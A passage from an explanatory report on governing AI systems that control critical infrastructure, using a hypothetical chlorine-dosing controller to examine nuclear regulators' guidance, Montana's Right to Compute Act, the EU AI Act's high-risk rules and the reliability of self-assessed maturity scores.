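The turbine adviser in the regulators' example would also belong at level C, though someone using the NRC's autonomy levels could easily have classed it as harmless. The table supports the narrower reading of "safety decisions" in the joint guidance on OT, because it puts setting the ordinary dose at level C and deciding when to stop the pump at A1.

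TR 5469 is informative, so it contains no requirements and a vendor cannot claim to comply with it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification intended to make such claims possible. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. The requirements would help operators by giving assessors something specific to check. A vendor that cites TS 22440 should state which version it used and supply the assessor's report, because citing the number alone does not show compliance.

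### A simple system around a complicated one

TR 5469 and the nuclear regulators favour similar architectures, in which a simpler system enforces limits on the AI because engineers cannot yet prove that the AI is reliable. Lee and White write that such limits may let operators trust the wider architecture rather than the AI component. They recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, and add that AI may sometimes be an unnecessary complication.

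At a 2024 NRC conference, speakers described a machine learning controller that kept a tank level steady at a chemical plant, which an ordinary controller could not do. It worked perfectly once trained. Bye considers what a nuclear plant would require of such a controller, starting with confinement, which limits it to a few known inputs and outputs. Engineers can then test it for exactly that use. If the controller still fails, a separate safety system deals with the consequences, and the safety claim depends on that system.

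For use C, the PLC's limits and its fallback to the old loop would form the inner layer. The utility would add an independent cut-off as the outer layer, using a separate chlorine sensor and a hard-wired relay to stop the dosing pump. Neither the AI nor the PLC would be able to override this cut-off.

Only the cut-off needs a SIL. The PLC's limits and fallback make demands on it less frequent. The utility can change the limits and fallback without requalifying the cut-off, as long as demands do not become more frequent.

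The calculation depends on the cut-off being independent. If the utility saved money by connecting it to the sensor that use C already reads, the cut-off would do nothing when that sensor falsely read low. If one in ten dangerous situations began that way, then with a dangerous situation every five years, an unprotected overdose would occur about once in 50 years instead of once in 2,000, and a better relay would make almost no difference.

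Stopping the pump leaves the water without chlorine, so the utility also needs a second safety function for low chlorine. This function might close the outlet from the works while the city draws on stored water, for as long as that water lasts. Lee and White acknowledge that in some uses conventional technology cannot prevent the consequences of a failure, and that some consequences are so severe that using AI at all would be very hard to justify.

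The return to AI control also needs a rule. Lee and White list it among the matters to settle when people and AI share control, along with how to recognize that a person needs to step in. If use C resumed automatically as soon as the river cleared, it might switch on and off several times in one storm. It would be better for an operator to restore it after testing a sample by hand.

### What the NRC found in its own rules

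In June 2023 the NRC began to assess whether its regulations and guides were adequate for AI. The Southwest Research Institute, which carried out the assessment, found potential gaps in 71 of the more than 500 regulatory guides it examined. These guides explain acceptable ways to meet the NRC's rules. Nuclear Engineering International describes eight categories of gaps.

The largest category concerns periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where guides imply that a person does the work. Guides in other categories imply the same about operators' actions in general, or about radiation safety, where certain tasks are reserved for certified professionals. Another category covers how to keep control room air breathable in an accident, but in a plant without operators the same equipment might only need to protect the machines. There is also a category for training, because it is unclear whether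 operators should still learn to use controls that AI normally handles.

The regulations are more flexible than the guides. Most require an action to be completed without specifying that a human must do it. They also generally leave the calculation method open, except for emergency core cooling and metal toughness, where they call for physics-based models. This flexibility makes AI easier to introduce, but a rule written when only a person could do a task may rely on human judgement without mentioning it. An AI system could then comply with the text without exercising that judgement.

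*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that an NRC working group then discussed nine options for responding and preferred various kinds of guidance, including a general regulatory guide on AI. The less desirable options included new rulemaking, reliance on industry standards, and doing nothing. The research institute had recommended guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the documentation of calculations. An operator with use C would need the guidance on rare-event testing and fail-safe design most.

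In November 2026 the NRC still described its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas where more guidance might help. Its staff had said the same since at least February 2025, when Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quoted one of its data scientists. The *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* finds that the framework does not explicitly address AI or autonomous control, although the existing requirements for digital instruments and controls apply. These descriptions can both be true, because an applicant knows the level of safety it has to reach but not what evidence from a learned model the NRC would accept. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, both the applicant and the reviewer struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

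The most specific recent work concerns AI that gives advice. In February 2026 the NRC issued a report on grading systems that monitor the condition of equipment. Scrutiny depends on four factors: how much the equipment matters for safety; whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts; what its failure would cause; and how well proven the technology is. The utility could apply all four to use B in an hour. A related study of machine learning for condition monitoring was still a draft in March, according to the agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The NRC has nothing as detailed for AI that operates a reactor.

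The NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) includes a maturity scale ending in "Optimized". The scale measures how well the NRC uses AI in its own offices and does not apply to AI in a plant.

### Autonomy for small reactors

On 1 May 2026, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* proposed rules known as Part 57. According to the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, the rules would let applicants include features for remote or autonomous operation and would adjust staffing requirements to suit. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet of reactors. The NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation by 15 June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

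Part 57 was probably still a proposal in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) describes a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the May 2025 executive order that Part 57 also implements.

The proposal covers only reactors with simple designs and a low potential for releasing radiation, and it does not depend on AI having become reliable. The analysis can concentrate on the worst accident anyone can postulate. These limits reduce the harm an autonomous controller could do, which would move it from region four towards region two on the regulators' chart. Bye expects full autonomy to become acceptable on similar terms, in remote places where the worst case is tolerable, but expects ordinary plants to keep needing human oversight.

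Some of the risk returns when a fleet of reactors shares the same model. If a hundred small reactors run it, one training mistake could affect all of them on the same day, and a single operator could not attend to a hundred alarms. Lee and White warn about such common-cause failures where several sites use the same AI.

The water utility can reduce the harm its controller can do, even though it cannot change how many people it serves. If the dosing pump can deliver five times the chlorine needed in the worst flood, the utility could replace it with one that delivers only slightly more than the flood dose. The largest possible overdose would be much smaller, whatever command the AI, the PLC or an intruder sent the pump.

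## Laws on AI that controls critical infrastructure

Most of the frameworks operators use to assess their AI are voluntary, but Montana and the European Union each require some of the same work by law. Montana's law appears to cover AI controllers like use C but requires very little of the operator. The EU's AI Act requires much more, but use C may not count as high-risk under it.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

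The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), Senate Bill 212, took effect when Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025. Its main purpose is to protect computing from regulation. It allows state and local governments to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is the highest standard that US courts apply and is very difficult to satisfy, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

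One section requires an organisation to develop a reasonable risk management policy when it uses a "critical artificial intelligence system" that controls a critical infrastructure facility, in whole or in part. The policy must consider NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO's AI standard or another recognised framework for AI risk. MultiState counts 22 categories of facility, including power plants and water systems.

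The operator must develop the policy "after deploying the system", and the Act sets no deadline. The example water utility could connect use C to the dosing pump in January and still be drafting its policy in December. NIST's framework, by contrast, calls for evidence of safety before deployment.

A system is critical if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) does not define that term, but it exempts narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work, cybersecurity tools and chatbots with an acceptable use policy. Use A is probably exempt as a chatbot, and use B doesn't control anything. The vendor of use C might argue that calculating a dose within fixed limits is a narrow procedural task. That argument would be weak because a wrong dose could make a city's residents ill, but the definitions do not rule it out.

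The Act cites the ISO standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", evidently an error for ISO/IEC 42001. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the codified text, contains the same error. It should make little practical difference, because ISO/IEC 42001 would count as another recognised framework.

### The duty that the sponsor removed

Senator Daniel Zolnikov's original bill, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), would have required much more of an operator.

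| Subject | Bill as introduced | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the AI | The operator must be able to return to human control within a reasonable time | No duty |
| Effects of a shutdown | The operator must consider them | No duty |
| Fallback | The policy must include one, with a plan for running without the AI | No duty |
| Review and testing | The operator must review the policy every year and test it | No duty |
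| Outside frameworks | None named | The policy must consider at least one |
| Plans under federal requirements | Not mentioned | Count as compliance |

Zolnikov himself requested the change in the Senate's energy and technology committee, according to a marked-up copy of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025). In the title, "a risk management policy" replaced "shutdown capabilities". Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still described the bill in January 2026 as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". An operator who relied on the tracker would think the law was stricter than it is.

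The amendment also changed the Act's list of compelling government interests. The original list included ensuring that people could shut down the AI at a critical facility and take back control. The amendment replaced this with ensuring only that the facility develops a policy. A Montana county that later wanted to require a tested fallback at a privately owned waterworks could not rely on a listed interest. The county might still win, because the list is not exhaustive and safe drinking water is a strong interest, but it would have to make the case in court.

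### What a regulator could enforce

The Act does not name a regulator, set a penalty or require operators to file their policies. An official who obtained the utility's policy could check that it existed and referred to a framework. The word "considers" gives the official little more to check, because the utility could write that it had considered NIST's outcome on failing safely and decided not to test use C in a flood.

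"Reasonable" is a stronger word because courts already use it to judge negligence. After an overdose, residents' lawyers could argue that no reasonable policy would leave the fallback untested. But that argument would help only after people had been harmed, and the Act does not give residents a right to sue.

The exemption for federal plans weakens the duty further, because the Act does not require the plan to cover AI. Federal law already requires all but the smallest US community water systems to prepare emergency response plans, so a utility might claim that it had complied before it bought use C. A court could reject that claim because the exemption is in a section about AI, but the wording does not rule it out.

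Supporters mostly defend light regulation in general. MultiState reports that Zolnikov said other states were going in the wrong direction "because of fear-mongering" and being unfair to business. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* argues that many new state AI laws micromanage developers and users and cede America's competitive edge to rivals such as China. The Montana Senate unanimously approved the bill on second reading, according to Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*.

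Practical arguments also support the lighter duty. A badly timed shutdown can be dangerous, but the original bill already required operators to consider the effects of a shutdown and to have a fallback. A law that refers to the latest version of a framework can keep up with technology without a new vote, but the legislature could have added that reference and kept the test.

Critics object to right-to-compute laws altogether. Gizmodo reported that the laws would make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI, just as large companies were racing to build data centres. Under Montana's law, the same high standard could apply to a local rule about chlorine dosing.

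Other states have considered similar bills. The American Legislative Exchange Council's model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, repeats Montana's preamble with a blank for the state's name. The *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which a House committee has reported, would also require risk management policies for AI-controlled critical infrastructure. New Hampshire's bill did not become law and went to interim study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Gizmodo also mentions a bill in South Dakota and one in Idaho that did not get past committee.

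### What the EU counts as high-risk

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended for use as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI built into trains or aircraft may be high-risk under separate rules for regulated products.

The EU changed its definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. According to an explanatory recital, a system intended solely for purposes such as optimisation or automation has no safety function.

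The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this more narrowly for infrastructure. An AI system must perform at least one of six functions:

- detecting dangerous situations
- detecting the need for maintenance that prevents danger
- preventing harm
- controlling or limiting harm
- mitigating its consequences
- controlling or supervising another safety system.

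The draft ties these functions to protecting the physical integrity of the infrastructure and excludes AI used only for optimisation or cybersecurity. The national government must also have designated the operator as critical under a separate EU directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same system falls outside the high-risk category if an undesignated operator uses it.

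The classification depends on what the system is for, so adding human approval does not change it. The US nuclear regulator's autonomy levels depend instead on how much a person does.

The Commission gives examples in its draft and on its page *Critical Infrastructure*.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | AI used as a pressure sensor | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predictive maintenance of a pipeline that has independent safety systems |
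| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Detecting anomalies for an operator to check |
| Road traffic | AI that adjusts traffic lights | AI that analyses traffic flow but changes nothing |
| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load |

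The two electricity examples are hard to tell apart, because in both the AI detects anomalies and a person decides what to do. The Commission excludes one of them partly because an operator checks the output, which is hard to reconcile with its position that human involvement does not matter.

Use B is also a borderline case. The draft covers AI that detects worn parts if neglecting them could directly lead to harm, but it excludes the pipeline example because other safety systems operate independently. Use B might therefore be high-risk when it monitors the only chlorine pump, but not when it monitors a river pump that has a spare.

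The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the guidelines will not settle every case. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026).

### The duties from December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. The reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

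Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a vendor has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it may keep selling the same model unchanged. For systems intended for public authorities, vendors and operators must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The example utility could count as a public authority if the city owns it. It is unclear whether retraining the model in use C would be a significant change. If it is, the exemption might lead a vendor to delay an update that would make the dosing safer.

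Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. A utility that built its own dosing model would be the provider.

| Duty | Who must meet it | What it would involve for use C |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Identify how the dose could go wrong, and test the model against measures set in advance |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider, through the design | Let operators override the model and stop it in a safe state |
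| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Provider | Cope with faulty readings and attacks, for example by having a backup |
| Proper use (Article 26) | Operator | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the model, monitor it and keep logs |

For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment body. A vendor's declaration that use C complies would therefore be a self-assessment, and the utility should ask for the test results that support it.

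The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to keep logs for at least six months. If the river floods once a year, the utility could meet this minimum and still delete the record of one flood before the next, so it should keep several years of doses and sensor readings. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not enough evidence of oversight. The evidence should include a named reviewer, the point at which that person intervenes, and a record of what happened when the AI behaved abnormally.

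The operator must also suspend a system that may put health or safety at risk and notify the provider and the authorities, according to a checklist by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The treatment works has to keep dosing while the system is suspended, so in practice the EU duty requires the kind of fallback that Montana's legislature removed from its bill. EU countries must set penalties for breaking the rules, whereas Montana's Act has none.

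### Would a certificate or a maturity score be enough?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering the treatment works would be good evidence of compliance in Montana, because the operator would already have a policy and a process for assessing risk. But the certificate does not automatically count as compliance, because the Act gives that status only to a plan prepared under federal requirements.

Montana's law requires a policy, so a maturity score alone would not be enough. A utility could base its policy on a maturity model if the model counted as a recognised risk management framework for AI. An AI maturity model such as the Cloud Security Alliance's would be more likely to qualify than C2M2, which covers cybersecurity in general.

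In the EU, neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor a C2M2 workshop would be enough for an AI system to be presumed to meet a legal requirement. That presumption applies only if the system conforms to a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU lists in its Official Journal. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one such standard for high-risk AI. It covers quality management at AI providers, so it would help the vendor of use C more than the utility. The certificate or workshop could still supply some of the records that a regulator would request.

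### Use C under both laws

Montana's law probably covers use C, because the AI controls part of a water system and a wrong dose could harm people. The utility would need a policy, which could be very short.

Use C's status under EU law is less certain. Chlorination exists to protect health, which supports treating use C as high-risk. The definition also supports this, since it includes components whose failure would endanger people. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the definition can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. The traffic light example supports the same classification, because that AI adjusts a process directly, as use C does.

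On the other hand, the vendor could describe use C as a way to optimise chlorine use. The draft guidelines also focus on the physical integrity of infrastructure, whereas chlorine protects the people who drink the water. Recital 55 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) includes systems that directly protect people's health, but it also describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function", and a treatment works can hardly function without dosing.

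The Commission would also take into account any backup that directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. An independent chlorine cut-off might therefore help take use C out of the high-risk category. That gives operators a reason to install one, but the AI Act would not require anyone to test a cut-off that contains no AI. The utility would have to rely on water law or functional safety standards for testing.

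Since use C may or may not be classified as high-risk, the utility should get the vendor to explain in writing why it does or does not consider it high-risk. The utility can also make compliance with the high-risk requirements a condition of the contract, which the Commission's draft expressly allows. For its own policy, the utility could copy the clause that Montana deleted and replace "a reasonable amount of time" with the handover time it has set for use C.

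## Whether maturity scores can be trusted

Montana's law does not require an outside assessor, and neither does the EU's AI Act for critical infrastructure. Most maturity scores also come from the organisation itself. A self-assessed score is direct evidence only of what a group of people agreed to write down on a certain day. Whether it can be relied on for more depends on whether another assessor would have given the same score, whether staff do what the answers describe, and whether organisations with higher scores have fewer or milder incidents. There is fairly good evidence that answers and practice can differ widely, but little on whether assessors agree and even less on incidents. None of this evidence comes from AI controllers.

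### Defence contractors that scored themselves

The best evidence on self-reported scores comes from the US Department of Defense (DoD). Since 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information have had to meet NIST's 110 security requirements for it. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, so the lowest possible score is -203. The DoD's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) gives self-assessed scores a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor generated them.

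In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company its score was actually -142, according to the Department of Justice. The two scores differ by more than three-quarters of the scale. MORSECORP later agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations of cybersecurity fraud.

Cases that end in a settlement are probably among the worst, so they show how wrong a score can be but not how often scores are wrong. Audits provide a little more evidence. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the DoD's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation of NIST's requirements. The inspector general blamed contracting officers, who had not verified compliance. For a 2019 audit, the inspector general chose 26 of 12,075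 contractors without random sampling and assessed nine of them. Neither audit was large enough to give a failure rate for the industry.

The DoD's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it announced in 2019 and simplified in 2024. Despite the name, a contractor's level depends mainly on how sensitive its information is. At Level 2, many contractors would have had to hire an accredited assessor to read their policies and technical records, interview staff and test some of the safeguards. Self-assessments became part of new contracts on 10 November 2025, and outside assessments were due to follow a year later. On 13 July 2026 the DoD suspended the outside assessments, mainly because of their effect on small businesses.

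The DoD estimated that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, including $31,000 for the assessor. The US Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000. CSIS points out that some critics confuse the cost of the assessment with the larger cost of meeting requirements that had applied for years. Assessors were also in short supply, with 633 certified by late 2025. The shortage would probably be worse for outside checks on AI controllers, since an assessor would have to understand both learned models and process control.

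*CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the consultancy Hive Systems, reports that a DoD task force had outlined several reforms by the end of October, including a narrower restart of the outside assessments, but that the department had approved none of them. Contractors therefore still score themselves, with occasional government checks.

Their scores have risen quickly. MeriTalk (2026) reports an annual study for which Merrill Research surveyed 302 contractors.

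| Year | Average self-reported score | Contractors extremely or very confident in their own score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | -12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned the study and benefits when contractors doubt their scores. The figures may also reflect real improvement, and the prospect of an outside assessment may have made contractors more careful about what they vouched for. But among those that had already had an outside assessment, only 63% passed at the first attempt, although 97% had paid a specialist firm to help them prepare. Companies that volunteer early are probably better prepared than most, so the industry-wide pass rate could be lower.

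### Whether a second assessor would agree

To test agreement, two assessors would score the same organisation independently. The percentage of matching answers overstates agreement, because two assessors who pass nearly everything will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when assessors agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

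Suppose two groups at the example water utility each assess C2M2's 36 asset practices. Each group passes 30 practices, and they give the same verdict, pass or fail, on 30 of the 36 (83%). If each group had assigned its 30 passes at random, they would still have agreed on about 72% of the practices.

kappa = (0.83 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.4

The groups' agreement is only 40% of the way from chance to perfect. C2M2's all-or-nothing rule could magnify the difference. If one of the six disputed practices is at MIL1 and every other failure is at MIL3, one group would put the domain at MIL0 and the other at MIL2.

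Nobody seems to have published such a test for C2M2 or any of the AI maturity models, but CMMC provides indirect evidence. Its assessors are trained and certified, and they work from 320 detailed objectives. Even so, the Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's assessment companies, wants fewer "inconsistent conformity interpretations". The task force's options also include more consistent guidance for assessors. If trained assessors interpret 320 objectives differently, people who fill in a ten-minute questionnaire will probably differ more.

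A utility can run a small version of the test at almost no cost. The day and night shifts could each answer the same ten questions about use C, then meet to discuss only the answers that differ. If the day shift says that any operator may switch off the AI and the night shift says that operators must phone a supervisor first, the disagreement is more useful than either score. Agreement would not prove that both shifts are right, since they may have read the same outdated procedure.

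### Ninety per cent visibility

People can also give wrong answers in good faith. The Cyber AB had to meet the same NIST requirements as the contractors, and admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than a later practice assessment and the official one. It explains that when security staff report a gap to their managers, the gap may look like their own failure. The Cyber AB has an interest in promoting outside assessment, but its explanation is plausible and applies equally to an engineer grading a dosing model they recommended buying.

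When a self-assessment covers AI, staff may not know the answers. Cycode argues that self-assessment fails because AI maturity models start by scoring an organisation's visibility of its AI, which is where it is weakest. Its main evidence is a survey in which 90% of organisations claimed visibility of their AI, while 59% confirmed or suspected shadow AI. The Purple Book Community, a group of security professionals, ran the survey with the security vendor ArmorCode and questioned more than 650 senior security leaders in North America and Europe, according to Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026).

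The 90% and 59% add up to 149%, so at least 49% of the respondents gave both answers. But the answers contradict each other less than Cycode suggests. A security manager can have a good view of most AI use and still suspect that they are missing some, and one who has confirmed a case of shadow AI has evidently been looking for it.

Fewer organisations claim visibility of their AI use when surveys ask about full visibility. Protiviti, a consulting firm, surveyed 345 executives, board members and IT leaders in February 2026. It found that 47% of large organisations lacked full visibility of their employees' AI tools and 65% reported problems with shadow AI, according to BriefGlance's *47% of Large Enterprises Lack Visibility Into Employee AI Use*. In Cycode's own survey of 400 organisations, all of which had AI-generated code, only 19% claimed complete visibility of where and how they used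 AI. Another survey asked 235 security leaders in the US and UK about discoveries instead of opinions, and 75% had found unapproved AI tools, according to The Daily Star's *Most companies can't control their own AI, survey finds*.

ArmorCode, Protiviti and Cycode all sell products or advice that worried managers might buy, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion. But their surveys all found that unapproved AI is common, which is enough reason to check how an inventory was compiled before accepting that it is complete. The surveys mainly cover staff tools and software development. Software that looks for chatbots on the office network would not find a dosing model inside a sealed control unit, so the utility would also have to review its equipment purchases and ask each vendor whether its products contain AI.

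### Higher scores and fewer incidents

Energy companies and utilities had the highest AI governance scores of ten industries in a survey of more than 450 organisations by Kiteworks, a data security vendor. In *The best-governed sector in recent survey keeps losing data anyway*, Balonis (2026) contrasts this with Verizon's count of 597 utility incidents with confirmed data loss. Balonis, who works for Kiteworks, concludes that leading a maturity index is not the same as preventing a breach.

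The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison cannot show whether maturity helps. Attackers pursue some industries harder than others, and Balonis notes that espionage was a motive in 71% of utility breaches. Even the best sector can be poor. Across all industries in the survey, 70% of organisations had no switch to stop their AI in an emergency, and 67% lacked audit records that would reveal tampering. A proper test would need maturity scores and incident data for individual organisations.

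Studies of the electric power sector have not run that test. *Evolving Maturity Models for Electric Power System Cybersecurity* (2025) examines five attacks, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the attacks that cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. The researchers broke each attack into steps and checked them against safeguards from C2M2, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and other documents. For each step, they scored a safeguard 1 if it would have prevented, detected or softened the step, and 0 if not. They concluded that the frameworks could have significantly reduced the likelihood and effects of the attacks.

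This method is a good way to find gaps in a framework. It provides weak evidence that a high score prevents attacks, because the researchers knew how each attack worked before they chose the safeguards, and did not compare the victims with similar companies that escaped. They acknowledge that tests of these frameworks in real infrastructure remain limited.

Insurers have more reason than most to find out who suffers losses. Rosson, Rice and colleagues built an insurance model that separates individual power companies by risk and recommends safeguards for each (*Incentivizing Cyber Security Investment in the Power Sector*, 2019). Such a model still has to be tested by checking whether the companies it rates as riskier make more claims. That test would need better incident reporting, which Rosson and colleagues hoped wider use of insurance would bring.

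Even with good data, a simple comparison could mislead. In this invented example, large utilities attract more attacks and also tend to score higher.

| Utilities | High scorers with an incident | Low scorers with an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Small | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All | 26 of 100 (26%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

High-scoring utilities have fewer incidents than low-scoring ones among both large and small utilities, but slightly more overall. Better monitoring would distort the overall comparison further, because a utility that improves its monitoring will discover incidents it used to miss. A comparison can also make the scored practices look more effective than they are. A capable manager may both raise the score and prevent incidents, in which case another utility that copied only the paperwork would gain nothing. The most convincing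 study would randomly choose which utilities receive help with their practices first, then compare their incidents with those of the utilities still waiting.

Serious incidents are also rare. Suppose 5% of low-scoring utilities and 2.5% of high-scoring ones have one each year. Researchers would need to follow about 900 utilities in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. The Department of Energy doesn't collect C2M2 scores, so there is no existing dataset to draw on.

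No study appears to link AI maturity scores to incidents or insurance claims. The main independent models are so new that few organisations can have used one for long. Meanwhile, a utility can test its own safeguards, such as the fallback for use C.

### When the level becomes the goal

Totals and averages can hide a dangerous gap even when every answer is honest. The Cyber AB considers multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, the most valuable single safeguard against the attacks that defence contractors report most often. A contractor without it can still score 105 out of 110. Similarly, use C could pass 19 of 20 checks and score 95% without an independent chlorine sensor.

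A score also becomes less informative once people work towards it. The Cyber AB describes exercises carried out only to satisfy assessors, such as risk assessments worded to match the keywords that assessors would look for. The DoD evidently suspects that this is common, since it asked industry whether companies perform self-assessments "only for compliance purposes", in questions reproduced by the SBA Office of Advocacy. Cycode has seen the same problem with targets. SANS and the Cloud Security Alliance both advise that no single level suits everyone, but this advice has usually disappeared by the time a model reaches a steering committee, and Level 5 has become the target.

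Setting a target for a safety measure could make a plant with an AI controller less safe. Suppose the utility's board wants the PLC to override use C no more than five times a month. Engineers could meet that target by spending months improving the dosing model, or by widening the PLC's limits in an afternoon. The board should therefore see the limits beside the number of overrides, and someone whose performance is not judged by that number should approve any change to the limits.

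Scores also go out of date. A CMMC certificate generally lasts three years, and the DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the programme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). AI systems can change much faster. Suppose the vendor updates use C every month, and each update has a 5% chance of undoing something that the last assessment confirmed, such as the model's behaviour in cloudy water. After twelve updates, the chance that the annual score is still accurate is 0.95 to the power of 12, or 54%.

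Cycode suggests refreshing the evidence continuously, even if auditors insist on scoring once a year. Each claim should have a document or record that a named person can produce within one business day, and the assessor should leave the answer blank if none exists. Cycode sells software that produces such records, but the rule works without it. One business day is too slow for some records at a treatment works, where the operator on shift needs to know immediately which version of the dosing model is running and when somebody last tested the fallback.

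### Planning without prediction

Defenders of maturity models can accept most of these criticisms, because a planning tool does not have to predict incidents. The Department of Energy presented an earlier edition of C2M2 for electricity companies as a planning tool, with each company setting its own targets. APPA, the association of US public power utilities, worked with the department and the consultancy Axio on a scorecard with recommended targets for its members. A small utility without a security department can use those targets to decide what to do next year. If the exercise leads it to archive old versions of its dosing model, the utility has benefited, even though its maturity level may not predict incidents.

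That is a good defence of a score used only within the utility. It does not extend to insurers setting premiums or customers choosing suppliers, because they need the score to be accurate and to help predict future losses. Even a planner has to assume that the practices are worth their cost. That assumption is easier to justify for an independent chlorine sensor, for which engineers can give a physical reason, than for another policy document.

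Practitioners' experience can also guide what belongs in the plan. In 2026 the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, asked chief information security officers in defence, finance, healthcare, energy and IT to assess the security problems AI was creating. According to the Alliance's president, Larry Clinton, each was responsible for an organisation already running AI at production scale. They described what was failing, which governance practices were inadequate and what would have to change. They also answered the same four questions, on gaps in policy, general remedies, remedies for their own sector, and how industry and government could best ensure good governance.

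Clinton's main finding is that the same models, suppliers and ways of using AI appear in all five sectors, so five separate sets of rules would multiply costs without improving security. This is informed opinion rather than a measurement of whether any practice works. The alliance also started from a policy it already favoured, in which companies commit to demonstrated security practice in return for government incentives. Its finding about common suppliers probably holds for office assistants. It is less convincing for AI controllers, because a model that balances a power grid has little in common with one that doses chlorine, and the five sectors did not include water or transport.

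The alliance wants its research to produce a governance model that government and industry can both use. If that model rewards demonstrated practice, operators will have the same reason to overstate their practices as the defence contractors had. If a utility could win a grant by reporting Level 4, an outside assessor would need to confirm the rating, and the DoD has found that assessors are expensive and scarce.

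## The frameworks tested on plants that AI already controls

Companies have let AI control real equipment for years, and these systems can provide a harder test of the frameworks than an invented chlorine controller. One well-documented system runs a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant, and another runs the cooling of Google's data centres. Most published accounts come from the companies that built or bought the systems, so the accounts are better evidence of how the controllers work than of how well they perform.

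### Two valves at a chemical plant

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi. A distillation column separates the butadiene from other hydrocarbons that boil at almost the same temperature. Until 2022, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, day and night, to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while recovering as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. They did this because conventional automation could not handle sudden changes in the weather.

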